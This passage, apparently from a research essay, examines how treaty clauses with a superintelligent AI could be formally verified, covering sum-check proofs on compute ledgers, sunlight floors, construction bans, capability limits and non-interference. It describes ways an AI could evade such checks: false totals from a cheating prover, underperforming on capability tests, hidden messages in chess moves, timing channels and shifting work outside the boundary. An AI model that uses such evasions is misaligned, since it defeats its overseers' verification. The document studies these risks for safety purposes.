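The summing protocol from the first section, called sum-check, can be run on a small ledger covering one window and eight sites. In units of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cap is 50 and the readings are 7, 4, 9, 3, 6, 8, 5 and 10. They add up to 52, so the AI is over the cap before any margin is applied.

Label the sites 000 to 111 in binary, and let P(x₁, x₂, x₃) be the polynomial that has degree 1 in each variable and equals each site's reading at its label. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 matters. An honest prover claims 52 and proceeds as follows.

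1. The four sites whose labels begin with 0 total 23, and the other four total 29. The prover sends the line through these two values, 23 + 6X. The verifier checks that 23 + 29 = 52, draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 12, and computes 23 + 72 = 95. The prover now has to defend 95.
2. With x₁ fixed at 12, each reading a from the first half merges with its partner b from the second half to give a + 12(b − a). The first pair, 7 and 6, gives −5, which is 96 modulo 101. The four merged values are 96, 52, 62 and 87. The first two total 47 and the last two 48, so the prover sends 47 + X. The verifier checks that 47 + 48 = 95, draws 40 and gets 87.
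3. Merging again leaves 49 and 38, and the prover sends 49 − 11X. The verifier checks that 49 + 38 = 87, draws 7 and gets −28, which is 73.

The prover has now reduced the claim about the total to the claim that P(12, 40, 7) = 73.

A cheating prover would want to claim 48, which is below the cap. The honest first line gives 52, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 23 + 2X. The table shows how this might go with the same random numbers.

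| Round | Honest line | False line | Random number | Honest value | False value | Number that would have saved the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 + 6X | 23 + 2X | 12 | 95 | 47 | 0 |
| 2 | 47 + X | 20 + 7X | 40 | 87 | 98 | 55 |
| 3 | 49 − 11X | 46 + 6X | 7 | 73 | 88 | 18 |

Every false line passes its own check; in round 2, for instance, 20 + 27 = 47. But a false line meets the honest one in at most one point, and the cheating goes undetected only if the verifier draws that point. The chance of this is at most 1 in 101 per round, so over three rounds the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most 3/101, about 3 per cent. Five independent runs reduce this bound to about one in 43 million.

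She must do the last step herself, which is to compute the true value of P(12, 40, 7) from all eight readings. She multiplies each reading by a weight computed from 12, 40 and 7. The weight for site 000, for example, is (1 − 12)(1 − 40)(1 − 7) = −2,574, which is 52 modulo 101. The eight weights are 52, 74, 14, 51, 81, 57, 49 and 27, and the weighted readings add up to 2,396, which is 73 modulo 101. This matches the honest prover's value and shows that the 88 is false.

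She could have added up eight readings herself, but the protocol helps when the ledger is long. If she draws her three numbers in advance and keeps them secret, she can weight each reading as it arrives, add it to a running sum and then discard it, so she never has to store the ledger. This requires the readings to reach her directly from the meters. If only the AI holds the ledger, she needs a cryptographic commitment, with the drawback already described.

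Modular arithmetic can also make a breach undetectable. If the modulus is 101, a ledger total of 153 leaves the same remainder as a total of 52, and a single reading of 100 counts as −1. Drafters therefore need a prime modulus larger than any total the meters could produce, and a check that each reading lies in its permitted range.

### Clause 2 in full

Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could gather the other 99.99999995 per cent. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that the smallness of Earth's share gives an AI no reason to leave it to people if the AI gains nothing by doing so. He notes that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about 170 billion dollars, is 77 dollars, and that Arnault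 does not hand 77 dollars to anyone who asks. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had argued in a 2023 exchange with Soares that an AI might care about people very slightly, and that this could be enough when the share is so small. Neither argument can settle what a particular AI would want. The small share matters for an agreement because the AI would give up very little by accepting clause 2.

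Clause 2 sets a minimum, so its inequality is the reverse of clause 1's. The obvious unit is watts per square metre. Sunlight outside the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 at Earth's average distance from the Sun. Without a correction for distance, the minimum would have to be about 1,316 to allow for July, when Earth is farthest from the Sun. The AI could then block more than 6 per cent of the light in January, when Earth is closest, and still comply.

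The floor on sunlight should apply at each of many points, which satellites can sample, rather than to a total over the whole planet. The disc that Earth presents to the Sun covers about 127.5 million square kilometres, so an object that blocked 1 per cent of it would leave 1.3 million square kilometres in darkness at any moment.

Natural variation decides the tolerance. The Sun's output varies by about 0.1 per cent over its eleven-year cycle, and large groups of sunspots can cut it by about 0.3 per cent for a few days. A daily floor of 1,355 leaves room for that. But the AI could hold the light at 1,355 permanently, a cut of 0.44 per cent. Climate models suggest that a cut of a little under 2 per cent would offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so this one would offset about a quarter of it. A second floor on the yearly average removes most of that slack. With s(j, d) as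 the average reading of satellite j on day d, corrected for distance, and a measurement error of at most 0.5, the clause becomes:

- For every satellite j and day d: s(j, d) − 0.5 ≥ 1,355.
- For every satellite j and every 365 consecutive days: the average of s(j, d) over those days, minus 0.5, is at least 1,359.

The formula omits "reduce", so the AI is responsible for any dimming, whatever the cause, except eclipses by the Moon, whose dates astronomers can list in advance. The verifier therefore does not have to determine what caused the dimming, but the AI is responsible even for changes in the Sun that it did not cause. Because the measurement is taken above the atmosphere, volcanic dust cannot cause a breach, but neither can reflective particles that the AI releases into the air. Those particles would need a separate cap, in tonnes, with the same form as clause 1.

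### When the cap holds and its purpose fails

An AI could comply with both clauses and still defeat their purpose. Clause 2 measures power, so an AI that filtered out visible light and returned the same power as infrared would satisfy both floors while crops died. Clause 1 limits the rate of computation, so a project spread over a year can use about twelve times the cap. It also counts only floating-point operations, and a chip that computes with analogue circuits may perform none. An energy cap closes that gap because it applies however a chip computes. The 390,000 H100s would use about 200 gigawatt-hours in 30 days at full power. But chips perform more operations per joule with each generation, and a superintelligence would probably design better ones, so a fixed energy cap would allow more computation over time.

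Work can also move outside the boundary. The AI might give a company a useful program that the company then runs on its own exempt machines. The European Commission's rules leave a similar opening by excluding parent models, although a parent that a company puts on the market is counted separately. Scher and Thiergart list distributed training, which spreads one run over many small sites, among the core difficulties of verification.

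The most persistent problem with compute caps is that algorithms become more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that pace, a cap held fixed for five years would allow as much capability at the end as a cap about 180 times larger would have allowed at the start. Across the plausible range of halving times, that multiple runs from about 20 to about 4,100. These figures cover only the main phase of training and only methods that human researchers found.

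The usual reply is that the parties can revise the cap. Miotti calls compute thresholds imperfect proxies for capability and proposes that states review them at least once a year. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the head of a new international agency can change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's council approves it. The draft also addresses the cause of the problem by restricting research that would make AI development more efficient. A division of the agency would interpret which research is covered, so the precise cap in one article depends on human judgement in another.

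Experience in the EU suggests that a power to revise a cap may go unused, and that there can be pressure to loosen the cap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology requires it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that, by April 2026, dozens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to an update. Unlike a bare cap, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and lets a company above it argue that its model is not one, but both routes depend on a human decision.

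For clause 1, the parties could instead write the revision into the formula, so that the cap after m months is 10²⁷ × 2^(−m/8). The clause would stay fully formal, and revisions would need no vote. After two years, the cap would be about 3.5 times too loose if the true halving time were five months, or about 2.4 times too tight if it were 14 months. The parties could correct the schedule by testing the best known methods, but the cap would still be too high if the AI knew better methods and did not disclose them.

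A compute cap that falls as fast as efficiency improves would drop to 1/32,768 of its initial value after ten years, or about a dozen H100s. An AI that needed more than that to run would have to stop existing to comply, so it would have good reason to refuse the clause or break it.

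## Bans on building certain things

A ban on construction needs a rule that sorts objects into banned and permitted, whereas a cap only needs a total to compare with a number. Clause 3 of the specimen agreement bans everything on an agreed list, and clause 4 bans any system more capable than the present one. What a proof can show about either clause depends mainly on how the drafters define the banned class.

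### Four kinds of definition

Drafters can define what a ban covers by listing structures, setting a threshold on something measurable, describing a function ("anything that can do X") or naming a purpose ("anything meant for X"). *Article II* of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft uses the last three to define the chips it controls. An "advanced" chip is one made with a 28-nanometre or finer process (a threshold), and an "AI chip" is one designed primarily for AI computations (a purpose). The term "AI chip" may also cover other hardware that people could effectively repurpose (a function). A note adds that an annex would have to define the term more precisely, and such annexes are usually lists.

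A list is the easiest of the four to write as a formal predicate. Chemists can treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and software can convert each small molecule to a standard text code, so checking a molecule against a list means comparing strings. But a list covers only what its drafters knew about, and a builder can make a molecule that isn't on it by changing one atom.

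Thresholds are almost as easy to state formally, but a builder can stay just below them. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, so a builder could run the links at 24. The draft also counts chips "networked to perform workloads together", which closes the gap but requires an inspector to find out what the chips are doing.

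A ban that defines an object by its function covers things nobody has invented yet. However, the definition depends on everything the object could do, and a log shows only what it has done. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, faced this problem. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance over which its owner had tested it. Each side could observe the other's tests, but a missile tested only at short range counted as short-range even if it could fly farther.

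Bans defined by function are even harder to state for general-purpose machines. A factory full of programmable robots can make almost anything, so a ban on factories that can make a listed weapon would ban all such factories. If the ban covers only what a factory can make with its present instructions, the AI can comply until it loads instructions for making the weapon.

Two physically identical chemical plants may have different purposes, one making pesticide for farmers and the other making poison for an army, so even a complete physical description of a plant would not show its purpose.

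### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and with 193 member states, combines lists of chemicals with a purpose test. It defines any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medical research and protection against chemical weapons. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrows some of the Convention's principles.

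Chlorine shows why the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. Waterworks use chlorine to clean drinking water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War and in Syria. It appears on none of the Convention's lists, so whether a cylinder of chlorine is legal depends on whether it is meant for a waterworks or a bomb.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must routinely declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, and a state may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and a plant site must declare its production above 30 tonnes a year. Given an accurate inventory, a verifier could check these rules with a few comparisons. Some entries describe a family of molecules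 by a common core and a permitted range of attachments. One such entry can cover thousands of substances, and software can still decide whether a given molecule fits.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents from the 1970s onwards, but none was on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention in March 2018, when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The member states agreed to add Novichok agents in November 2019, and this first change to the schedules took effect in June 2020. The general purpose criterion had banned producing these substances as weapons since the convention took effect in 1997, but for 23 years no state had to declare them under the routine system.

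An AI that designs new materials faster than people can list them would make that delay much worse. A criterion based on purpose would not have this gap, but it cannot be used in a proof as it stands. Drafters can capture part of it formally in three ways.

- They can use quantities. The parties agree a maximum for each declared purpose, say ten grams of a toxin for medical research. A laboratory with five tonnes then fails the test. A laboratory with five grams passes, although its owner may be lying about the purpose.
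- They can presume the purpose from something measurable. Under *Article II* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and above the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The presumption makes intent a formal predicate for builders above the limits and leaves it as vague as before for everyone else.
- They can try to read the purpose from the AI's own program. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a similar idea, a rule that an AI never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, and note that verifying it requires a reliable way to extract beliefs, which is difficult with systems whose workings people can't interpret.

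The Convention also counts the chemicals, the munitions and the specialised equipment as chemical weapons "together or separately", so a state cannot evade the ban by storing the parts in different buildings. Clause 3 needs the same rule, or the AI could build every component of a banned machine and stop just short of assembling it. However, many components have innocent uses, so deciding which ones to ban again requires judging their purpose.

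### What Rice's theorem rules out

Many of the things a superintelligence might build are programs, which a ban could define by what they do. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that if a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose an algorithm could test whether any given program outputs a design on the banned list for some input. For any program p and input i, we could write a program q that runs p on i, ignores the result, and then prints a banned design. Since q prints the design exactly when p stops on i, testing q would reveal whether p stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the test cannot exist. The same argument works for other properties of a program's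 behaviour if the printing step is replaced with any program that has the property. If programs that never produce output already have the property, the argument applies to its opposite.

Rice's theorem concerns a single method that must work for all programs. It is still possible to settle the question for a particular program, and often easy. For example, a program that prints the date and stops will never print a weapon design. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a much larger example, the seL4 microkernel, which is the core of an operating system. People have proved important properties of it, with what Tegmark and Omohundro call gargantuan effort. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a researcher's intuition that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. That may be right, but it does not follow from Rice's theorem.

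The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many states, so in principle an observer could run it until a state repeated and then know everything it would ever do on that input. This helps little in practice, since a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. The argument holds if the machine is described exactly. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence that the machine is unsafe.

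### Permitting only what comes with a proof

Despite Rice's theorem, the parties can refuse every program that arrives without a proof. George Necula proposed this arrangement, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s for modest guarantees such as type safety, which prevents a program from misusing its data. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to powerful AI. People would write the specification, with AI helping them find omissions, and the AI would write the program and its proof. People would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker.

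A simple design avoids the obstacle of Rice's theorem. Suppose a machine may make only the parts on an approved list, and a large neural network that no one understands decides which part to make next. The designers put a small program between the network and the machine to check each request against the list and block any that are not on it. The proof that the machine makes only approved parts is short. If a request is on the list, the part is approved, and if it is not, the machine does nothing. The proof holds whatever the network does, because it doesn't depend on how the network works. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss "correct-by-construction" synthesis, in which software derives a program from its specification so that the program satisfies it from the start.

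A filter like this can enforce a rule only if the output alone shows whether the rule was followed. It can establish that each part is on the approved list, but not that nobody could assemble those parts into something dangerous. Proofs of harder properties have to cover the program's inner workings. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying systems will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to discover good algorithms, then use other AI tools to convert the algorithms into ordinary code. They expect little loss of performance because they think the advantage of neural networks is in learning algorithms rather than running them.

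Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, disputes this in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He says even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools. He also doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. A superintelligence could presumably find proofs that people and today's tools can't, which weakens the first point. The second depends on whether compact, readable programs exist for those tasks, which nobody knows. If they don't, an AI allowed to build only provable systems will have to build weaker ones. This is a commercial drawback, but the human side might welcome it in an agreement with clause 4.

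### Two claims about DNA

DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order, so a malicious customer might order something dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro write that in a provably safe infrastructure these machines "would not operate without a proof of safety", and that an AI designing biological products would release only designs "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replies that verifying that a sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

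Andrew Dickson, another critic, makes the same objection. He argues that the only precise way to predict how a new virus affects people is to simulate it in a complete human body over years. He compares this with a 2022 simulation of a single very simple cell, which covered 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated.

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. They assumed a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by a body such as a biosafety board, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is the filter from the previous example, and proving that it works requires almost no biology. Before the proof begins, biologists have to do the difficult work of judging which sequences are safe, and they could be wrong.

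The critics have grounds for the broader reading, because "provably safe for humans" is a claim about harm. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues contains both versions. One passage lists machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the tasks that need no complex specification. A later example specifies rejecting any sequence that someone could use to make substances harmful to health, and calls for a model of the relationship between molecular structure and disease. The first version defines what is banned by list, and the second by function. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds have a strong case against proving the second, but their argument about modelling the body does not apply to the first.

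Another of Dickson's objections does apply to lists. A buyer who receives a proof about a machine must still establish that the physical machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden circuit or manufacturing fault. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this problem and propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys, but they present such hardware as a research challenge.

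A list of banned sequences misses any danger that biologists have not yet recognised. A list of permitted sequences lets a dangerous one through only if the board approved it by mistake, but it blocks nearly everything, since there are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of just 200 letters. One contributor to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues has suggested a middle course of refusing a sequence unless a cautious model rules out that it could help a virus enter human cells. This test is much narrower than a test for harm and needs no simulation of a whole body, although it would also block some useful gene therapies. It still relies on a model of biology, and Hatfield-Dodds argues that such models only move the problem, because someone has to show that they match reality.

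### Clause 3 in full

Clause 3 is already a list, so the drafters mainly have to specify how to match things against it.

- List: each entry e is a published program that reads a design file and answers "match" or "no match" within a fixed number of steps. An entry can describe one object, a family of objects or a component.
- Record: before any production machine starts a job j, it logs the complete design d(j).
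- Condition: for every job j in the record and every entry e, e answers "no match" on d(j).

If the AI's machines do 10,000 jobs a day and the list of banned items has 200 entries, checking a year's record takes 730 million comparisons. The prover must show that the number of matches is zero. The sum-check protocol can verify a sum with that many terms in 30 rounds, but the proof must also show that each matching program ran correctly.

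The formula bans only what the list describes, so the parties would need a quick way to extend the list. They could instead require human approval for any design not already approved. If the AI proposed 10,000 new designs a day and each review took an hour, the humans would need 1,250 reviewers working eight-hour days. The reviewers would also have to recognise dangerous designs made by an AI much better at design than they are. The proof would then show that the AI built only what they approved, and the safety of the agreement would depend on their judgement.

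### Clause 4 and the meaning of "capable"

"No system more capable than the present one" defines a banned class by function and adds a comparison. Suppose the present system scores 80, 70 and 60 out of 100 on tests of mathematics, engineering and persuasion, and a proposed system scores 95, 60 and 60. If the subjects count equally, the proposed system has the higher average, 71.7 against 70. If engineering counts three times as much as each of the other subjects, it has the lower average, 67 against 70. The word "capable" does not specify which weights to use.

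A ban on any system that does better than the present one at even one task would avoid weighting the tasks, but it could cover a pocket calculator, which may well beat the present system at something, such as arithmetic per watt. A ban on only those systems that do better at every task would permit one that surpassed the present system at everything except chess. Both versions also refer to an unlimited set of tasks, so the drafters would have to replace it with a finite set of tests.

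A more serious difficulty is that tests can show that a system has an ability, while clause 4 requires evidence that the new system lacks one. The colour-blind verifier in the first section could learn that the prover saw a difference between her wallets because he kept naming the right one. If he had wanted to hide his ability, he could have guessed at random, and no number of rounds would have exposed him. Similarly, the AI could build a system that does badly on the agreed tests despite having the ability, much as a state could have avoided the limits on missile range by never testing a new missile at full distance. Scores also depend on how long the system may work, which tools it has and how many copies cooperate.

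Draft treaties avoid measuring capability directly. The If Anyone Builds It draft defines superintelligence functionally, as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". MIRI modelled its own ban on the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans the spread of nuclear weapons without defining them. Negotiators could do without a definition because a bomb is recognisable and an explosion settles doubtful cases, but nobody can run the corresponding test for an AI that might destroy humanity.

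*Article I* of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft treaty bans activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Treaty", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The stated reason is uncertainty about when further progress would produce one. The words "as described in this Treaty" refer to later articles, which set compute thresholds and restrict particular kinds of research. *Article II* describes "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially raise the risk of superintelligence, and also leaves the specifics to the later articles. Under *Article III*, a technical secretariat proposes changes to the technical definitions as needed. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a broad criterion that states the aim with a precise part that people have to keep up to date.

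In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their precise limits on training computation track capability only loosely. They write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they suggest cautious thresholds. Some well-known models, including DeepSeek-R1, took only about four or five times as much computation as their strictest limit allows. Like the If Anyone Builds It draft, they would also restrict research on algorithms. But whether a piece of research advances AI towards superintelligence again depends on its function, which a verifier cannot determine from a log.

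For clause 4, the parties could identify programs instead of comparing capabilities. They would record the exact files that make up the present system, and the AI would promise to run only those files and other programs on an approved list. Whether two files are identical is a formal predicate of the simplest kind. The rule would also forbid the AI from learning by changing its own parameters, and from repairing a fault without permission.

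Proof-carrying code could relax a ban on running new programs a little. The AI might be allowed to run a new program of any internal design if it proved that the program could output only, for example, a legal chess move. The proof would limit the program's effects on the world without measuring its intelligence. The program could still send a hidden message over many games, since a choice among 30 legal moves carries almost five bits. A stricter rule would allow only problems with a single correct answer and require a proof of each answer, so the program could choose only whether to answer.

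Even an AI that never changes a file can gain abilities by accumulating notes, tools and copies of itself. Clause 1 of the specimen agreement limits how many copies can run at once, but no clause limits what they write down. The If Anyone Builds It draft has a similar gap, because its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes any that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompting.

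## Non-interference

Under clause 5 of the specimen agreement, the AI does not interfere in human government. Lawyers and computer scientists define non-interference very differently. In international law, a state must not coerce another state in matters that the other may decide freely. In computer security, non-interference is the exact condition that nothing one user of a machine does affects what another user observes. The legal rule is closer to what people would want from clause 5, but only the technical rule is precise enough to use in a proof.

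### The duty between states

The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had supported the contras, an armed group fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion to influence matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. It called coercion the "very essence" of unlawful intervention. Coercion is plainest when a state uses force, either by sending its own army or by backing armed groups. The court found that American support for the contras was an unlawful intervention.

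Nicaragua also complained about economic pressure. The United States had ended its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. The court did not regard any of this as a breach of the duty. It treated territory separately. A state that flies aircraft over another without permission infringes its sovereignty, whether or not it is trying to coerce anyone.

### A machine with two bits

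Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published the technical condition in 1982, and military computing took it up, since a clerk with a low clearance should learn nothing from what a general types. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states it for a machine that moves from state to state as its users act. Each action belongs to one user, may change the state and returns an output. Suppose the users are an AI and some officials. For any sequence of actions α, let purge(α) be the same sequence without the AI's actions. The AI does not interfere with the officials if, for every α and every action a that an official might take next:

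output of a after α = output of a after purge(α).

Suppose a machine holds a private bit p, which belongs to the AI, and a public bit v, which records a decision of parliament. Both start at 0. The AI can only "flip", which changes p. The officials can "vote", which changes v, or "read", which returns v. In the sound version of the machine, a vote always changes v. After the sequence flip, vote, a read returns 1, and it also returns 1 without the flip. Removing the AI's flips from any other sequence likewise leaves the result of every read unchanged, because p affects neither votes nor reads.

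In the leaky version, a vote changes v only while p is 0. The sequence "flip, vote, read" therefore returns 0, while "vote, read" returns 1. The AI has interfered even though none of its actions changes v directly, because its flip changed the effect of the officials' vote.

### Why a log cannot settle it

Suppose inspectors have a perfect record of one run, in which the AI flips p twice, the officials vote, and a read returns 1. Both versions of the machine produce this record, so the inspectors cannot conclude from it that the AI has no influence. They also cannot conclude from the record "flip, vote, read 0" that the AI interfered. The leaky machine produces that record because of the flip, but a machine with a broken vote button also produces it, and its read would return 0 without the flip.

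Non-interference is a hyperproperty, a term introduced in Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009). Unlike a safety property, it cannot be checked one run at a time, because whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system could have produced. A breach consists of two runs in which the officials do the same things but see different results. Inspectors who can restart a small machine may find such a pair by experiment, but nobody can rerun an election with a different AI.

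### Two copies side by side

Computer scientists get around this with a method called self-composition, in which they examine an imaginary machine made of two copies of the real one. In the example, each action by the officials goes to both copies, while each flip by the AI goes to only one. Non-interference then becomes an ordinary safety property of the double machine, that the two copies of v never differ.

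The double machine has 16 states. In the sound version it can reach only eight, and the two copies of v agree in all eight. In the leaky version, one flip in the left copy followed by one vote leaves v at 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the method works, with k copies, for any condition whose violations can always be shown with at most k finite runs. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends it to a larger class of conditions and applies it to high-level industrial designs.

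For a finite machine, the search always ends. According to Finkbeiner (2025), *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, checking a condition that uses "for all runs" but never "there is a run" takes memory that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, roughly because the checker only has to store its current position. A machine with n bits has 2ⁿ states, and two copies have 2²ⁿ, so the memory needed is polynomial in n. The question is therefore in PSPACE, and by Shamir's theorem a sufficiently powerful AI could prove the answer to a weak verifier who has the machine's design.

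Shamir's theorem sets no limit on how hard the prover has to work. Two copies of a machine with only 100 bits have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ states between them, and no prover could visit them all. The AI would need a shortcut, and Rushby describes the standard one, called unwinding. The prover groups together the states that look alike to the officials and shows three things about single steps:

- The officials get the same output from states that look alike.
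- No action by the AI changes how a state looks to them.
- The same action, taken in two states that look alike, leads to two states that look alike.

The leaky machine fails the last test, because the states with v = 0 look alike whatever p is, but a vote gives 1 from one of them and 0 from the other. If the AI can find a suitable grouping, it can write out the argument in full and an ordinary proof checker can verify it without random questions. An interactive proof helps when the written argument would be too long for the human side to read.

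### When people behave unpredictably

The condition so far assumes a machine that always responds in the same way, but people don't. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) gives an example from article-review software. Strict non-interference holds there only if the editor always makes the same decision on the same information, so an editor who sometimes changes her mind would look like a leak.

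Generalized non-interference allows for this. For any two runs, it requires a third that combines the AI's inputs from the first with everything the officials did and saw in the second. Anything the officials see must therefore be possible whatever the AI does. Requiring this third run to exist makes the condition much harder to check. According to Finkbeiner, checking it takes memory polynomial in the number of states, and so exponential in the number of bits that describe a state. A single prover cannot prove every claim that takes that much memory to check.

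The condition is also too weak for politics, because it covers only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. An AI that raised the chance of a referendum passing from 50 to 99 per cent would satisfy it, since both results would still be possible. A stricter version would require the probabilities to stay the same, but the verifier would then need a model of voters to estimate them.

### The seL4 proof

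The method's largest success so far is with seL4, the verified microkernel mentioned earlier, which can divide a computer into partitions and control what passes between them. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of non-interference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. They assume that all the software in the partitions is malicious, that the programs cooperate, and that the attacker knows all the code. This suits an agreement with a superintelligence, because the proof does not depend on how clever the programs are.

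Murray and colleagues proved non-interference for a specification simpler than the C code. An earlier project, which took about 25 person-years, had already proved that the code does only what this specification allows. They estimate that working with the specification cut the effort about tenfold. But a hyperproperty that holds for a specification can fail for code that implements it, as an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows. Suppose a specification lets a program output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit satisfies this specification but leaks the secret. Murray and colleagues therefore had to use a version of non-interference that carries over from specification to code. If an AI proved clause 5 for a published design, the humans would also need assurance that the clause holds for the program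 that actually runs.

The proof rests on assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and the boot code. Later work, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe, removed some of these assumptions by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The guarantee begins only after a trusted starting program has set up the partitions and deleted itself. People making an agreement with a superintelligence might have no such trusted starting point, because the AI would already be running.

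The proof does not cover timing. A program in one partition can signal to the next by making a request to the kernel just before its turn ends, so that it overruns its share of time. Murray and colleagues argue that designers can narrow such channels on ordinary modern hardware but cannot fully exclude them. A superintelligence would presumably be good at finding them.

### Clause 5 taken strictly

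Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, divides the work into four stages: find out what a community needs, state those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify it. The seL4 project shows that the last two stages are feasible for a small system. Clause 5 is difficult at the first two.

If the AI takes the place of one user and human government takes the place of the other, the condition forbids nearly everything, and only an AI whose existence makes no difference to any official could comply. If the AI sells steel, the price falls and the treasury's revenue figures change. If it answers a minister's question, the minister has observed something that depends on the AI. The AI would also break clause 5 by giving notice of new facilities, as clause 6 requires, and by sending any message to prove that it had kept clause 5.

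A milder reading lets the AI act but requires that its private goals make no difference to what voters see. To check this, the verifier needs to know which part of the program holds the goals, and in a neural network nobody may be able to identify that part. This reading also allows the AI to campaign for one party, as long as it would do so whatever its goals were.

### Permitted channels

Drafters can instead permit some influence, most simply by naming the only channels it may use. In Rushby's example of a device that encrypts messages, text may pass from the private side to the public side only through the encryption unit, except for the address, which may go through a bypass. An agreement might similarly let the AI communicate with officials only through a registry run by humans.

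Suppose a third bit, m, is a mailbox that officials can read, and the registry has one action, "copy", which sets m equal to p. All three bits start at 0. The sequence flip, copy, read returns 1, and without the AI's flip it would return 0. The rule permits this because the registry acted after the AI did. In the sequence copy, flip, read, the registry does nothing after the flip, so the read must return the same value as it would without the flip. It does, since it returns 0 either way. In general, the verifier deletes an action by the AI only if no chain of later permitted steps connects it to the officials, and then compares outputs as before.

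This definition took a decade to get right. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to account for permitted channels was incorrect, and Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory definition. Rushby then argued that an important theorem of theirs was wrong, and used a computer to check the proof of his own theorem.

The rule specifies the route but not what the registry should do, which Rushby calls "a separate problem". A registry that forwards everything satisfies the condition, so the AI could still govern by sending messages through it. The list of channels is also hard to complete outside a computer. For example, a country's steel market connects the AI to the treasury, and so does a newspaper that prints what the AI writes.

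### Limits on the amount

A second repair limits how much information reaches the officials by any route. If the officials' own actions are fixed and the AI's choices can lead them to see at most 2ᵏ different things, at most k bits reach them. The limit holds if, among any 2ᵏ + 1 runs in which the officials act alike, at least two look the same to them. Self-composition can check this, but it needs 2ᵏ + 1 copies of the system, which is three for a limit of one bit and 1,025 for a limit of ten bits.

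For an open channel, it is easier to count the bits in the registry's log. The harder calculation is useful for hidden channels, such as processor timing, where a low limit may be the best engineers can achieve.

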